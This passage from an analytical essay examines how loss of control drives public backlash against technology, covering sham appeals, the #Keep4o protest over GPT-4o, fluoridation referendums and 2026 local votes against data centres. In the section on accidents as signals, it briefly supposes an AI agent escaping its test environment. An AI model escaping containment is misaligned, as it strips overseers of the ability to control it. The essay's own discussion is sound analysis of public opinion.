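An appeal or a human override would come closer to giving those people the control they lack. The only appeals process in the British experiment was badly run, so the experiment can't show whether a well-run one helps. Most Americans in Pew's survey said they wanted more control over AI, but that doesn't show whether they would mind AI less if they got that control.

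### Real control and the appearance of control

If letting people adjust a model's output by two percentiles can persuade them to use it, a company could calm its critics with controls that change almost nothing. Dietvorst's participants were not harmed, because the model beat their own guesses and they knew the limits of the adjustment, having had to type them out before starting. But the researchers never varied how good the model was, so the same small concession might also persuade people to use a bad one.

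A sham control can harm the people it calms. If an empty appeals process calms an applicant whom a hiring system has wrongly rejected, she loses the chance to correct the mistake, and the company loses a warning that its system makes mistakes. The panic patients who felt better with a dial that did nothing lost nothing by it, so their case doesn't show that sham controls are harmless in AI deployment. Whoever installs a sham control also has to be right that the technology is safe, because the control quietens the people most likely to notice if it isn't.

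The dispute over smart meters gave Dutch households more than the right to refuse one, which few of them used. The revised law also limited how often operators could read every household's meter. In 2014 the minister dropped the requirement for a remote cut-off switch, mainly because of cost and security, but also out of concern that bad publicity about the switch would make more people refuse. Because households could refuse, the government had a reason to care what the 98% who didn't refuse thought. If it had won over the senators in 2008 with a consent form that changed nothing, households would probably have ended up with a worse meter.

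A reasonable test of a control is what would change if a person used it, and whether she realistically could. She has to know about it in time, be able to afford it, and be able to find out whether it worked. An analogue meter passes easily for people who can pay, because anyone can see that it sends no readings. Having the operator stop reading a smart meter is a weaker control, because the household has to trust the operator to stop, though Dutch law requires it to. Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a Dutch computer scientist, doubted in Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!* that the revised law did much for privacy, and argued that households should have to opt in.

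An appeal button gives people real control if someone with the power to reverse the decision reviews the case, with any new information, while a reversal can still help. It doesn't if it only reruns the same software on the same data, or if a successful appeal comes after the employer has filled the job. A company could show that its button works by publishing how many people use it, how long they wait and how many decisions change. California's utility regulator gave the public only partial control over smart meter opt-outs. It held five public hearings in December 2012, after ruling that this stage of the case would not consider health effects. People could still influence the fees, but those who came to talk about radiation could not change the outcome.

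A human reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software is harder to judge, because she may be agreeing with good decisions. Suppose software rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer overturns 20 rejections, agreeing with the software 98% of the time. If all 20 rejections were mistakes, she has corrected 40% of the errors. If she picked them roughly at random, she has probably corrected one error and accepted 19 people the software had rightly rejected. Her agreement rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether her review helps.

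An employer could find out whether a reviewer catches the software's errors by slipping in cases the software is known to get wrong and counting how many she catches. It could also have her decide some cases before she sees the software's answer, since Dietvorst's first experiment suggests that seeing the answer first makes a difference. People who saw the model's forecast before making their own ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see it. Staying close to the model helped in the experiment because the model was good, but the same habit would make a reviewer miss the software's errors. A reviewer who has two minutes per case, or who must justify every disagreement but no agreement, will probably miss even more.

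A notice without an opt-out gives the person who reads it no control. Vermont's labels gave shoppers a choice because they could buy another product, but a job applicant has no such alternative if most employers use similar software. Such notices can still help people collectively, because a union, a journalist or a regulator could use them to find out which employers rely on the software and then press for a right to human review.

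## What a backlash is and how worry turns into action

A backlash is collective action, at some sacrifice to those taking part, to stop, reverse or restrict a change. Of the Dutch and Californian responses to smart meters, only the Californian one was clearly a backlash. Customers, residents and local governments in California resisted directly, whereas a legal study and a reluctant senate stopped the Dutch smart-meter bills.

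### Backlash and its neighbours

In a backlash, people give something up and act together, as when thousands agree to cancel their subscriptions until a company changes a policy. A poor opinion of AI is not a backlash, because people can hold it without giving anything up or involving anyone else. Someone who deletes a chatbot does as much as each of those subscribers, but she acts alone, and the company may never learn why she left. A critical newspaper column isn't a backlash either, unless it persuades readers to act.

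Lobbying is harder to exclude. A trade association that pays lobbyists to kill a bill is acting collectively, at its own expense, to stop a change. The best test is probably whether the opposition draws in people who would normally leave politics to others, and not just people who oppose bills for a living. That is a matter of degree, so a broad definition will always include some ordinary politics. SoRelle (2025), in a review of the political scientist Eric Patashnik's book *Countermobilization*, makes this objection to his definition. She doubts that patients who organise over the cost of their health insurance are engaged in a backlash, and suggests keeping the word for people who fear a loss of status. That seems too narrow for technology. It could include an illustrator who may lose status when clients switch to image generators, but would probably exclude someone who opposes a data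 centre because its noise keeps them awake.

Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, set three conditions for a backlash. Its supporters want to return to an earlier state of affairs, their goals and tactics break with the usual way of doing politics, and the dispute enters mainstream public debate. Nostalgia, emotional appeals and the breaking of taboos often help a backlash spread. It may then fade, create a new political divide, or succeed in restoring the earlier state of affairs.

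The condition about public debate is useful for technology because it separates a few angry users from a real dispute. The other two conditions leave out much of what matters. Opponents of AI often ask for things that have never existed, such as compulsory safety tests or a right to human review, rather than a return to the past. Many use ordinary channels. A town that votes down a data centre breaks no rule, but the developer still loses the site. Alter and Zürn also had national and world politics in mind, where opponents usually attack a change made by a public institution. But a company can alter a technology that millions of people use without any public decision for opponents to reverse.

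In *Backlash Against Rights*, Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez (2026) distinguish pushback from backlash more sharply. In pushback, opponents use established channels and accept the decision-maker's authority, while in backlash they attack the rules or the authority itself. On this view, suing over a data centre's permit is pushback, and campaigning to strip the planning board of its powers is backlash. The distinction matters to governments because they can answer pushback through the courts and hearings they already have.

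In *Backlash to Climate Policy*, Patterson (2023) took a middle course and defined backlash as an abrupt, forceful attempt by many people to reverse a policy, often but not always by extraordinary means. He thinks disputes over whether the policy is legitimate are central to it. Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed the climate literature in *Climate policy backlash* and concluded that researchers use the word inconsistently. They warned against defining it too neatly, however, because the same episode can be both ordinary and extraordinary politics and can have good or bad effects. The broad definition fits technology best, as long as "backlash" isn't taken to mean that the people involved are wrong.

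### From private worry to collective action

Most worried people never join a backlash. They usually join only when they have a grievance, someone to blame, a belief that acting could work, some organisation, and no easy way to escape the problem on their own.

People who feel a general unease about AI have nobody in particular to blame. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out that the targets of anti-AI protest are often unclear. Placards show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Vandals who attacked Mila, a research institute in Montréal, wrote "burn the data centers" on its walls. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that treating all of this as one thing called "AI" distracts people from the companies responsible for particular harms. That is plausible, though a vague common enemy can also unite people with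 different complaints, as long as somebody then picks a target.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. When leaving is easy, the people who care most may go, and the organisation gets fewer complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites studies of social media platforms suggesting that users are more likely to protest together when the company makes decisions alone, offers few ways to object, and has become too important to leave.

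This helps to explain why the many people who use and dislike chatbots have protested so little, since they can simply stop using them. A job applicant can't avoid AI screening so easily, but she probably doesn't know who else the software rejected, so she has nobody to organise with. A household beside a planned data centre can't easily leave either, but it can organise with its neighbours.

People who feel completely powerless may do nothing, because reactance, the urge to win back a lost freedom, can fade after repeated failure or once a restriction looks final. So a backlash may require both a loss of control and some hope of regaining it.

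Suppose each person's sense of control is scored from 0 to 1, her grievance is 1 minus that score, her hope of success equals the score, and her willingness to act is grievance times hope. Willingness is then 0.09 at a score of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 again at 0.9. If people are spread evenly along the scale, the correlation between control and willingness is zero, even though control completely determines willingness. Researchers who tested survey data only for a straight-line relationship would conclude that control doesn't matter.

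A person's grievance and hope usually concern different kinds of control, which a single score hides. The household's grievance is about control over exposure, and its hope is about collective control. Researchers who want to predict protest should ask about the two separately and look for people who report little control over exposure but high collective control. None of the AI surveys described so far did this.

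### Accidents as signals

A single event can supply several of these ingredients at once, and the size of the reaction may have little to do with the direct harm. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, compared the spread of information about a hazard to a signal passing through a series of amplifiers. Scientists, regulators, journalists, activists and friends each receive the information, drop some of it, stress the rest and pass it on. The signal grows when coverage is heavy or dramatic, when experts disagree in public, and when the words used have frightening associations, such as "dump" for a waste site.

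Kasperson and colleagues' main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation, more public opposition and less use of reactors around the world. Such effects can spread to people who had nothing to do with the event. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers expected to gain, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%. People can also play down a risk. Kasperson and colleagues thought the public took too little interest in radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt.

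How much an event alarms the public depends largely on what people think it reveals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm the whole country if people conclude that nobody understands or can control the technology. In other examples from Kasperson and colleagues, news that waste has leaked from a site suggests that its managers are not in control, and an official's resignation on grounds of conscience suggests that they are hiding something. An AI agent that got out of its test environment would probably be a strong warning signal even if it did no damage, because it bears directly on whether people can control AI.

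The framework is better at describing a reaction afterwards than at predicting one. Its list of possible consequences includes both protest and apathy, so either would fit. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling" framework and left open whether a full theory could ever predict how the public would respond to a new risk. They also denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, although amplification has to be judged against some baseline. For reactors, they could use engineers' estimates, but experts disagree so widely about the risks of advanced AI that it is hard to say whether the public has amplified or played down the danger.

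### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, though there had been no accident. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the feedback and the company restored GPT-4o as an optional "legacy" model.

Lai collected the 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read them and sorted the complaints. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it, with 6% describing both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice, and others said they had lost a friend.

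Every step from worry to action was present. The users had a clear grievance and a single company to blame, and OpenAI could easily reverse its decision because the old model still existed. The hashtag helped them find each other. Exit was unattractive, especially for people who thought of the model as a companion. One user had named his companion "Rui" and felt that Rui could not exist on any other model. Lai found few posts about moving to a rival service, and argues that voice is the only option left for people who can't take a companion with them.

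Lai also tested whether anger about lost choice was linked to a particular kind of protest. A computer searched each post for phrases about losing a choice and scored it from 0 (none) to 3 (coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed"). It then searched for language of rights-based protest (rights, consent or having a say) and relational protest (grief, friendship or betrayal). Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice in any form and 14.9% of the others, though the full pattern is less clear.

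| Language about lost choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The difference comes entirely from the coercive posts. The published percentages imply that about 83 posts mentioned lost choice and that 23 of them made a rights-based protest. About 31 of the 83 used coercive language, including 16 of the 23 protests. Of the other 52, 7 made a rights-based protest, or about 13%, slightly below the rate among posts that didn't mention lost choice. The study therefore suggests that people who felt coerced were more likely to talk about rights, but it doesn't show this for people who merely noticed a lost choice. Because 31 posts are very few, Lai treats the result as suggestive.

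Post length could explain some of the link, since longer posts are more likely to contain phrases from any list. But in that case, relational protest should also have risen with coercive language, and it didn't. The result fits reactance, because these users had lost a real choice.

The sample has bigger problems. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so a few prolific users could account for much of the pattern. People may also exaggerate their grief or anger for an audience. Most importantly, every post carried the protest's hashtag, so the study only compares protesters with one another and can't show why they protested when millions of other ChatGPT users did not. Lai sometimes writes that the loss of choice turned private grievances into collective protest, but the data only show that two kinds of language tended to appear together.

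Whether this was a backlash depends on the definition. The users wanted to restore an earlier state of affairs and reached the mainstream press, which meets two of Alter and Zürn's conditions, but posting and petitioning are hardly the extraordinary tactics they also require. It narrowly meets the broad definition, since posting is collective but takes little effort. The protesters were attached to an AI model and objected to a company taking it away, so this was not a backlash against AI. Losing control can therefore turn even AI's most enthusiastic users against the company that provides it.

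### What protests against AI target and achieve

Protests by people who never chose the technology are more common. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which identifiable people or groups made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. Some objected to a single result, such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match. Others objected to a system's design, its use for a purpose such as policing, the way an institution had adopted it, or the infrastructure behind it. People who began by contesting one unfair decision often went on to challenge the system that had produced it.

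The organisations usually resisted. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements to a customer. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that anti-discrimination law did not apply to it because it made no hiring decisions. The court rejected that argument. Both companies were trying to remove the "someone to blame" that protest needs.

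Four cases ended within a year. In 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades. Stanford University dropped one that had allocated COVID-19 vaccines, and two organisations shut down harmful chatbots. In each case the harm was immediate, people could easily see who had caused it, and the organisation had an easy alternative, such as teachers' grades. OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o fits this pattern too.

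Other disputes stalled despite having plenty of supporters and publicity. Google's employees helped end the company's role in Project Maven, a military contract, but could not stop Project Nimbus, because the contract with the Israeli government prevents Google from withdrawing its services. Authorities in São Paulo kept facial recognition on the metro, arguing that dropping it would cost more than keeping it. The open letter asking for a pause in advanced AI development achieved little or nothing. In all three, the harm lay mostly in the future and the demand threatened something the organisation cared deeply about. Fear that AI will escape human control has the same disadvantages. It may alarm more people than a bad exam grade does, but the resulting demands are much harder to win.

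Winning can also take many years. When Idaho cut disabled people's care budgets using a formula that it called a trade secret, the claimants stopped disputing the formula and argued that the state had given them no real chance to challenge the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but the state had still not finished putting it in place in 2026, 14 years after the dispute began. The claimants won on collective control and procedure years before they regained much control over outcomes.

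The 43 cases can't show how often protests succeed. Pi and colleagues relied on publicly visible disputes and drew partly on earlier research into algorithms that institutions had abandoned, so successful protests are probably over-represented. They also left out general online discussion. Their comparison of quick and stalled cases is more useful than any success rate, but they developed their explanations after seeing the results and did not test them on new cases.

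### Worry without a partisan conflict

Political parties could organise people who are worried about AI but have no particular dispute to join. To test how voters might respond, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Each person read either no statement or an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and offered three real Change.org petitions, one matching each statement.

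Many people were already worried. Among those who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign one of the petitions. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who said they would. Having to open another website at the end of the survey may have put off some of the others. The petition that asked for both innovation and protection for workers got 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

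The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. A stronger grievance was therefore not enough to make people act. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about three points. The paper's subtitle, which is that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, slightly overstates these results, because the reduction did not extend to the pessimistic statement, the one most like a call to action.

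Battiston and colleagues think parties had mostly left AI alone because politicians would gain little from using it to divide voters. The statements tended to move people away from the views they already held and towards the balanced petition. It is also unclear who will win and lose from AI in the long run, so it is hard for a party to know whose side to take. The researchers worry that voters who want action and see none will become apathetic, much as people with no hope of regaining control may withdraw.

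The experiment's invented politician belonged to no party, so the results can't show what would happen if a real party leader took up the cause and supporters followed. A follow-up survey of 2,991 respondents about two months later found that the effects on policy preferences had disappeared, although a single short text is a poor test of what a long campaign could do. The survey also predates the campaigns against data centres, which Luccioni and LaCroix describe as one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 midterm elections. That gives some support to Battiston and colleagues' view that opposition to AI does not divide neatly by party, but it also shows that people can mobilise without a party leading them. The petitions in the experiment asked for broad national policies, whereas residents fighting a data centre know which building they want to stop and who has the power to refuse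 it.

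## Local votes on imposed technology, from fluoridation to data centres

Residents of many American states can reject a technology in a local vote. They did so hundreds of times in the 1950s and 1960s, when health officials wanted to add fluoride to drinking water, and dozens of times in 2026 over data centres. Sociologists who studied the fluoride votes suspected that people who felt powerless were using the ballot to hit back at distant authorities.

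### Votes on fluoridation

Fluoridation raises the fluoride in public water to about one part per million to reduce tooth decay. According to *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001), the US Public Health Service supported a ten-year trial that began in a few cities in 1945, but recommended fluoridation nationwide in 1950, halfway through the trial. Opponents in Wisconsin replied that fluoride was a rat poison at higher doses and that putting it in everyone's water amounted to mass medication. Mazur thinks the early promotion was reckless given how little anyone knew about long-term effects, although a later review for the National Academy of Sciences found no credible evidence that fluoridated water causes cancer.

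Voters rejected fluoridation in 566 (59%) of the 952 referendums held between 1950 and 1966, according to *Fluoridation* (Quimby and Bennett, 1972), a report by the research service of the US Congress. In a literature review for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore report that voters approved 36% of 150 proposals between 1980 and 1988, while councils and other public bodies approved about three in four. The gap exists partly because councils tend to pass the question to voters once it has become controversial.

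Fluoridation takes away control over exposure because a household can't easily avoid tap water, but a referendum gives residents collective control over whether to fluoridate. In 1961 the sociologists William Gamson and Arnold Simmel linked the "no" vote to a more general feeling of powerlessness. *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (Martin, 1989) summarises this idea, which researchers called the alienation hypothesis. On this view, some people are poorly integrated into society, feel unable to affect events, and take any chance to attack groups they see as powerful. Fluoride was a convenient symbol of what those groups had imposed on them. Support for the hypothesis came from attitude surveys, interviews with opposition leaders and studies of their leaflets.

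If fluoride was only a symbol, people who feel powerless should also vote against proposals that put nothing in their bodies. Horton and Thompson (1962) tested this in two communities that had voted down school bonds, which are loans to pay for schools. People whose sense of powerlessness took the form of alienation from symbols of power in their community were more likely to have voted no, regardless of economic self-interest. Horton and Thompson interpreted these votes as similar protests by many isolated people rather than an organised movement.

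But someone can object to compulsory medication without feeling powerless about anything else. Quimby and Bennett, who considered the medical case for fluoride settled, concluded that the real dispute was about religious freedom, individual rights and self-determination in health. Mazur notes that several countries in Europe and Latin America add fluoride to table salt, which shoppers can choose not to buy, and that this seems to provoke less dissent. If so, people may mainly object to lacking control over their exposure, but Mazur's observation is only an impression, and those countries differ from the United States in many other ways.

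#### The challenge from local politics

The most damaging objection to the alienation hypothesis is that a lasting sense of powerlessness can't explain why people changed their minds within months. Polls often showed large majorities for fluoridation before a campaign, but large majorities then voted against it. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky proposed that voters heard apparent experts contradict each other, couldn't tell which of them had real authority, and chose what looked like the safe course. Martin objects that this doesn't explain why campaigns against fluoride kept succeeding while similar campaigns against pasteurised milk died out.

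In a 1969 study of more than 700 cities, Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal found that how a city was governed strongly influenced whether it adopted fluoride. Cities with partisan elections and few opportunities for residents to take part usually adopted it, while those with nonpartisan elections and more open procedures were more likely to hold a referendum, and therefore to reject it. Chadwick and colleagues report that support from mayors and civic organisations also made adoption more likely in cities of 10,000 to 100,000 people, and that a later study found much the same in smaller towns. On one account, established leaders often withdraw when a campaign turns nasty, and voters take their silence to mean that the proposal has lost its legitimacy.

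Martin sees a conflict between these findings and the alienation hypothesis, because the communities that gave people the most chances to participate were the most likely to reject fluoridation. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Crain and his colleagues compared cities, whereas the hypothesis is about individuals. Chadwick and colleagues note that more educated individuals were more likely to support fluoridation, yet middle-class cities had more trouble adopting it than poor ones did. Powerless residents might have opposed fluoride equally everywhere, but only the open cities let them vote on it.

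Gamson later argued that people are easiest to mobilise when they distrust the government but believe they can influence politics. This fits the idea that a backlash needs both a grievance and some hope of success. The evidence has been mixed, and some studies found the pattern only among conservatives.

### Data centres on the ballot

Until 2026, Americans who opposed a data centre had to fight it through councils, planning boards and courts, and they sometimes won. Pi and colleagues mention activists who blocked projects in Indiana and Missouri. In Peculiar, Missouri, the aldermen removed data centres from the zoning rules in 2024 after residents objected.

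The first municipal referendum against data centres in the United States seems to have taken place in April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin, according to Katzenberger (2026), *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*. The city has about 12,000 people and was to host a large data centre campus. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city creates any tax district worth $10 million or more, a common way to finance such projects. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted on a permanent ban, and early results suggested it would pass easily, according to Baustin (2026), *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*.

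New York State began a one-year pause in July 2026, but Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium. After the veto, communities turned to the ballot instead, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Three Maine communities approved six-month moratoriums in November.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) shows that 13 of them asked voters to allow data centres or express support for them. CNBC's description of all 41 as proposed restrictions, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), is therefore inaccurate.

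| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | All passed |
| Ban large data centres, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | All passed |
| Pause building for six months | 3 | All passed |
| Apply zoning rules to unzoned areas | 2 | Both passed |
| Require voter approval for certain large developments | 2 | Both passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers who want tax incentives | 1 | Passed |
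| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Both passed |
| Require a review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |
| Rezone land or allow data centres at a site | 5 | All failed |
| Uphold terms for a village's negotiations with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | All failed |

Developers got the result they wanted only in Harwood. Voters elsewhere approved 27 measures and defeated 13, so they must have understood which answer would keep data centres out, rather than simply voting "no" to anything unfamiliar, as a confused or resentful voter might. Sapolsky's explanation can be kept if it is modified to say that uncertain voters choose whichever answer leaves the town as it is.

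The 40 victories are not independent evidence, because Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven, and four of Ohio's were in the town of Wilmington. Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force. Many reached the ballot only because opponents were already organised. In Wilmington, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning for a $6 billion project and submitted 1,529. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 they needed, so there was no vote. The results therefore probably overstate how strongly a typical American town would have voted against data centres.

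### How opinion changed

Polls suggest that a typical town would have voted against data centres by late 2026, though probably not a year earlier. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) cites an earlier poll by Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, in which 44% of Americans supported data centres and 42% opposed them. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 75% opposed having one nearby and about 15% supported it. Support fell among both Republicans and Democrats. A Fox News poll in July found 70% against.

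Other pollsters found less opposition, partly because they let people say they were unsure. In June, the advocacy group Climate Power found that 44% opposed a data centre in their own community, 35% supported it and 22% were unsure (*Data Center Survey Memo*, 2026). The same respondents supported building data centres in the United States by 43% to 34%, so some of them objected only to having one nearby. By October, ABC News reported that about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own community.

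Wording may matter even more. Two YouGov surveys conducted a month apart produced very different results. In November 2025, 40% of 1,000 Americans supported a data centre in their area and 32% opposed it, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Clark and Halsey (2026) of the California Institute of Technology found that in December, more than 60% of 2,000 registered voters opposed local "AI data centers". The word "AI" may have roughly doubled opposition, but the second survey also left out people who were not registered to vote, and the two may have offered different answer options. Researchers could test the word's effect cheaply by including it for a random half of respondents.

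The alienation hypothesis does not easily explain a change as fast as the one Heatmap reported, or the swings over fluoride. Americans are unlikely to have become so much more powerless in general within a year. They could have come to feel powerless about data centres in particular as developers proposed more of them, but then the proposals would have caused the change, and the feeling would be at most an intermediate step.

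In 2026 candidates from both parties accused their opponents of favouring data centres, unlike the mayors who had backed fluoride or fallen silent. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that in Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. A Democratic pollster quoted by Alexander described the opposition as a bottom-up movement, with politicians following the voters.

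### Why residents object

The simplest way to separate the explanations is to ask people for their reasons. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports that 58.8% of respondents would think of higher energy or water prices if someone proposed a data centre nearby, and 50.4% of environmental harm. Only 27.1% would think of jobs and 26.7% of tax revenue. In the Fox News poll, energy and water were the leading reasons for opposition, far ahead of dislike of AI.

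People aren't always good judges of their own reasons, however. Harvard's Salata Institute described a more careful analysis of the November 2025 survey, which was designed by the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. The survey asked how a large facility nearby would affect the local economy, lasting employment, pollution, electricity prices and quality of life. People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. When Ansolabehere took the other four beliefs into account, the gap fell to roughly 18 points. Beliefs about quality of life were twice as important as beliefs about electricity prices in explaining support.

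Quality of life is a vague category, though, and could cover noise, traffic, the loss of farmland or annoyance at learning about a project after officials had agreed to it. None of the five beliefs concerned AI or whether residents had any say, so the survey can't show how much either matters.

In Ansolabehere's comparison with other projects, data centres were less popular than car factories and online retailers' warehouses, but much more popular than petrochemical plants, which 23% supported and 52% opposed. He concluded that people judge data centres like any other big industrial project. That was a fair conclusion in November 2025, but most of the fall in support came later.

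Residents have asked for more say over data centres. In Minnesota they have called for a ban on non-disclosure agreements and a two-year pause on the largest data centres, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Big Tech wants to build a data center in your city* (2026). These agreements can stop officials from telling residents who wants to build and on what terms, which leaves residents little collective control until it is too late to influence the project. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists local control among voters' concerns in November, alongside electricity costs and the speed of AI construction.

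It is harder to tell how much opposition to data centres comes from people feeling they had no say. *Local Community Opposition to Data Centers Is Clear and Growing* (2026) sorted the concerns raised about data centres at local government meetings into 15 topics, including electricity, land use and traffic. None of the topics was AI itself or the lack of a say, and the closest was "agreements or deals". November's ballot measures are no clearer. Only two gave voters the power to approve projects, while 20 banned or paused building. But people who resent having had no say may well use their first chance to block projects, so a ban fits that complaint as well as worry about bills.

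### What a vote on a building can show about AI

The votes show that people will act against data centres as well as complain about them. They count as a backlash by almost any definition, since organisers had to collect signatures, residents had to turn out, and most of the measures had legal force.

It is much less certain that this was a backlash against AI. Data centres also store bank records and stream films. A resident who uses a chatbot every day can vote against a local data centre, knowing that another town may accept it, and one who fears that nobody can control AI may still vote for the tax revenue. When candidates critical of data centres did well in several states in 2025, Fortune (2025) pointed out that no exit polls had shown whether voters had the issue in mind. A vote on a single data centre is even weaker evidence of a voter's view of AI.

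Worry about AI could still make people more likely to turn out against a data centre they dislike for other reasons. Fluoridation offers a precedent. Mazur found that opposition to it peaked in the early 1950s and in 1964, when fear of communism was high, and again around 1970, as the environmental movement rose. The arguments barely changed, but national anxieties gave activists and journalists more energy. The timing of opposition to data centres counts against this explanation, however. Between the spring and summer of 2026, Annenberg recorded a sharp rise in opposition to local data centres but no rise in the share of people who expected AI to harm the country.

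Some evidence suggests that local experience of data centres also affects opposition. *Why better-off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, in the Athens Independent, reports that opposition is more common where data centres already operate, though the researchers could not tell how much of it came from that experience and how much from broader anxiety about AI. Clark and Halsey found little difference between regions, but regions are too large to show the effect of living near a data centre.

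Residents who vote down a data centre gain control over one site and avoid its noise, but they gain no more control over how their employer or hospital uses AI, and the vote does not make AI systems more controllable. Refusals could slow AI down only by making computing scarce or expensive everywhere. They may already be having some effect, since the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* estimates that public opposition has stopped projects worth billions of dollars.

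### Payment and a formal say

Developers could try to buy support, but there is little sign that this has worked in a public vote. University of Virginia researchers asked more than 3,200 adults to name the price of their support for a data centre, and described that support as "costly and scarce". In the university's *Data Center Opinion Project*, 65% opposed a data centre in their local area and fewer than one in five supported one. Climate Power found that well-paid local jobs were the most convincing argument for a data centre, but most people in Verasight's survey did not think of jobs.

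In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected the terms meant to guide the village's negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX, which suggests they didn't want to bargain, or at least not on those terms. Voters in Perry, Ohio, took a softer line by requiring developers who want tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Neither result shows how voters would respond to a generous and credible offer. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar towns that received different offers.

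Giving people a formal say has clearly changed outcomes, mostly by stopping projects. Besides the 40 results in November, voters favoured limits in all six of the earlier votes that Bonatesta counted. It is less clear that having a say makes people less hostile. Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, rated fluoridation on 13 qualities that affect public outrage, and one of its worst scores was for leaving people out of the decision. He advised health officials to share control with the public, even though this would make referendums more likely. Officials who took that advice in the 1960s would probably have lost the vote, whether or not sharing control made people less angry.

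Voters did sometimes approve fluoridation. It won 19 of the 32 referendums held between 1989 and 1994, and passed in San Antonio and the county that includes Las Vegas in 2000. By then, people may have become used to fluoride through toothpaste and the experience of neighbouring towns. Familiarity may not help data centres in the same way if people who live near them like them less.

In some towns, residents were not allowed to vote. In Independence, Missouri, opponents petitioned for a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre, but a judge ruled in March 2026 that the city's ordinance was not subject to one. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. If losing collective control makes people more hostile, residents of these towns should oppose data centres more than residents of similar towns where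 opponents lost a vote. None of the surveys above made that comparison.

Port Washington, along with Grove City in Ohio and Janesville in Wisconsin, may soon provide better evidence. Grove City now requires voter approval for any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville requires voter approval for projects costing more than $450 million on one former industrial site. Developers in these places will have to put specific projects to voters, with whatever jobs, payments and noise limits they are willing to offer. If voters approve some projects and refuse others, the terms matter, but if they refuse every project, the lack of a say was probably not why they objected.

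## Nuclear power and genetically modified food

It will take years to see how the 2026 votes affect the data centre industry. The disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food are older, and in both, public opposition led to laws that lasted for decades. Countries reacted very differently to the same reactors and soybeans, so it is possible to check whether people resisted most where they had least control.

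### American nuclear power before 1979

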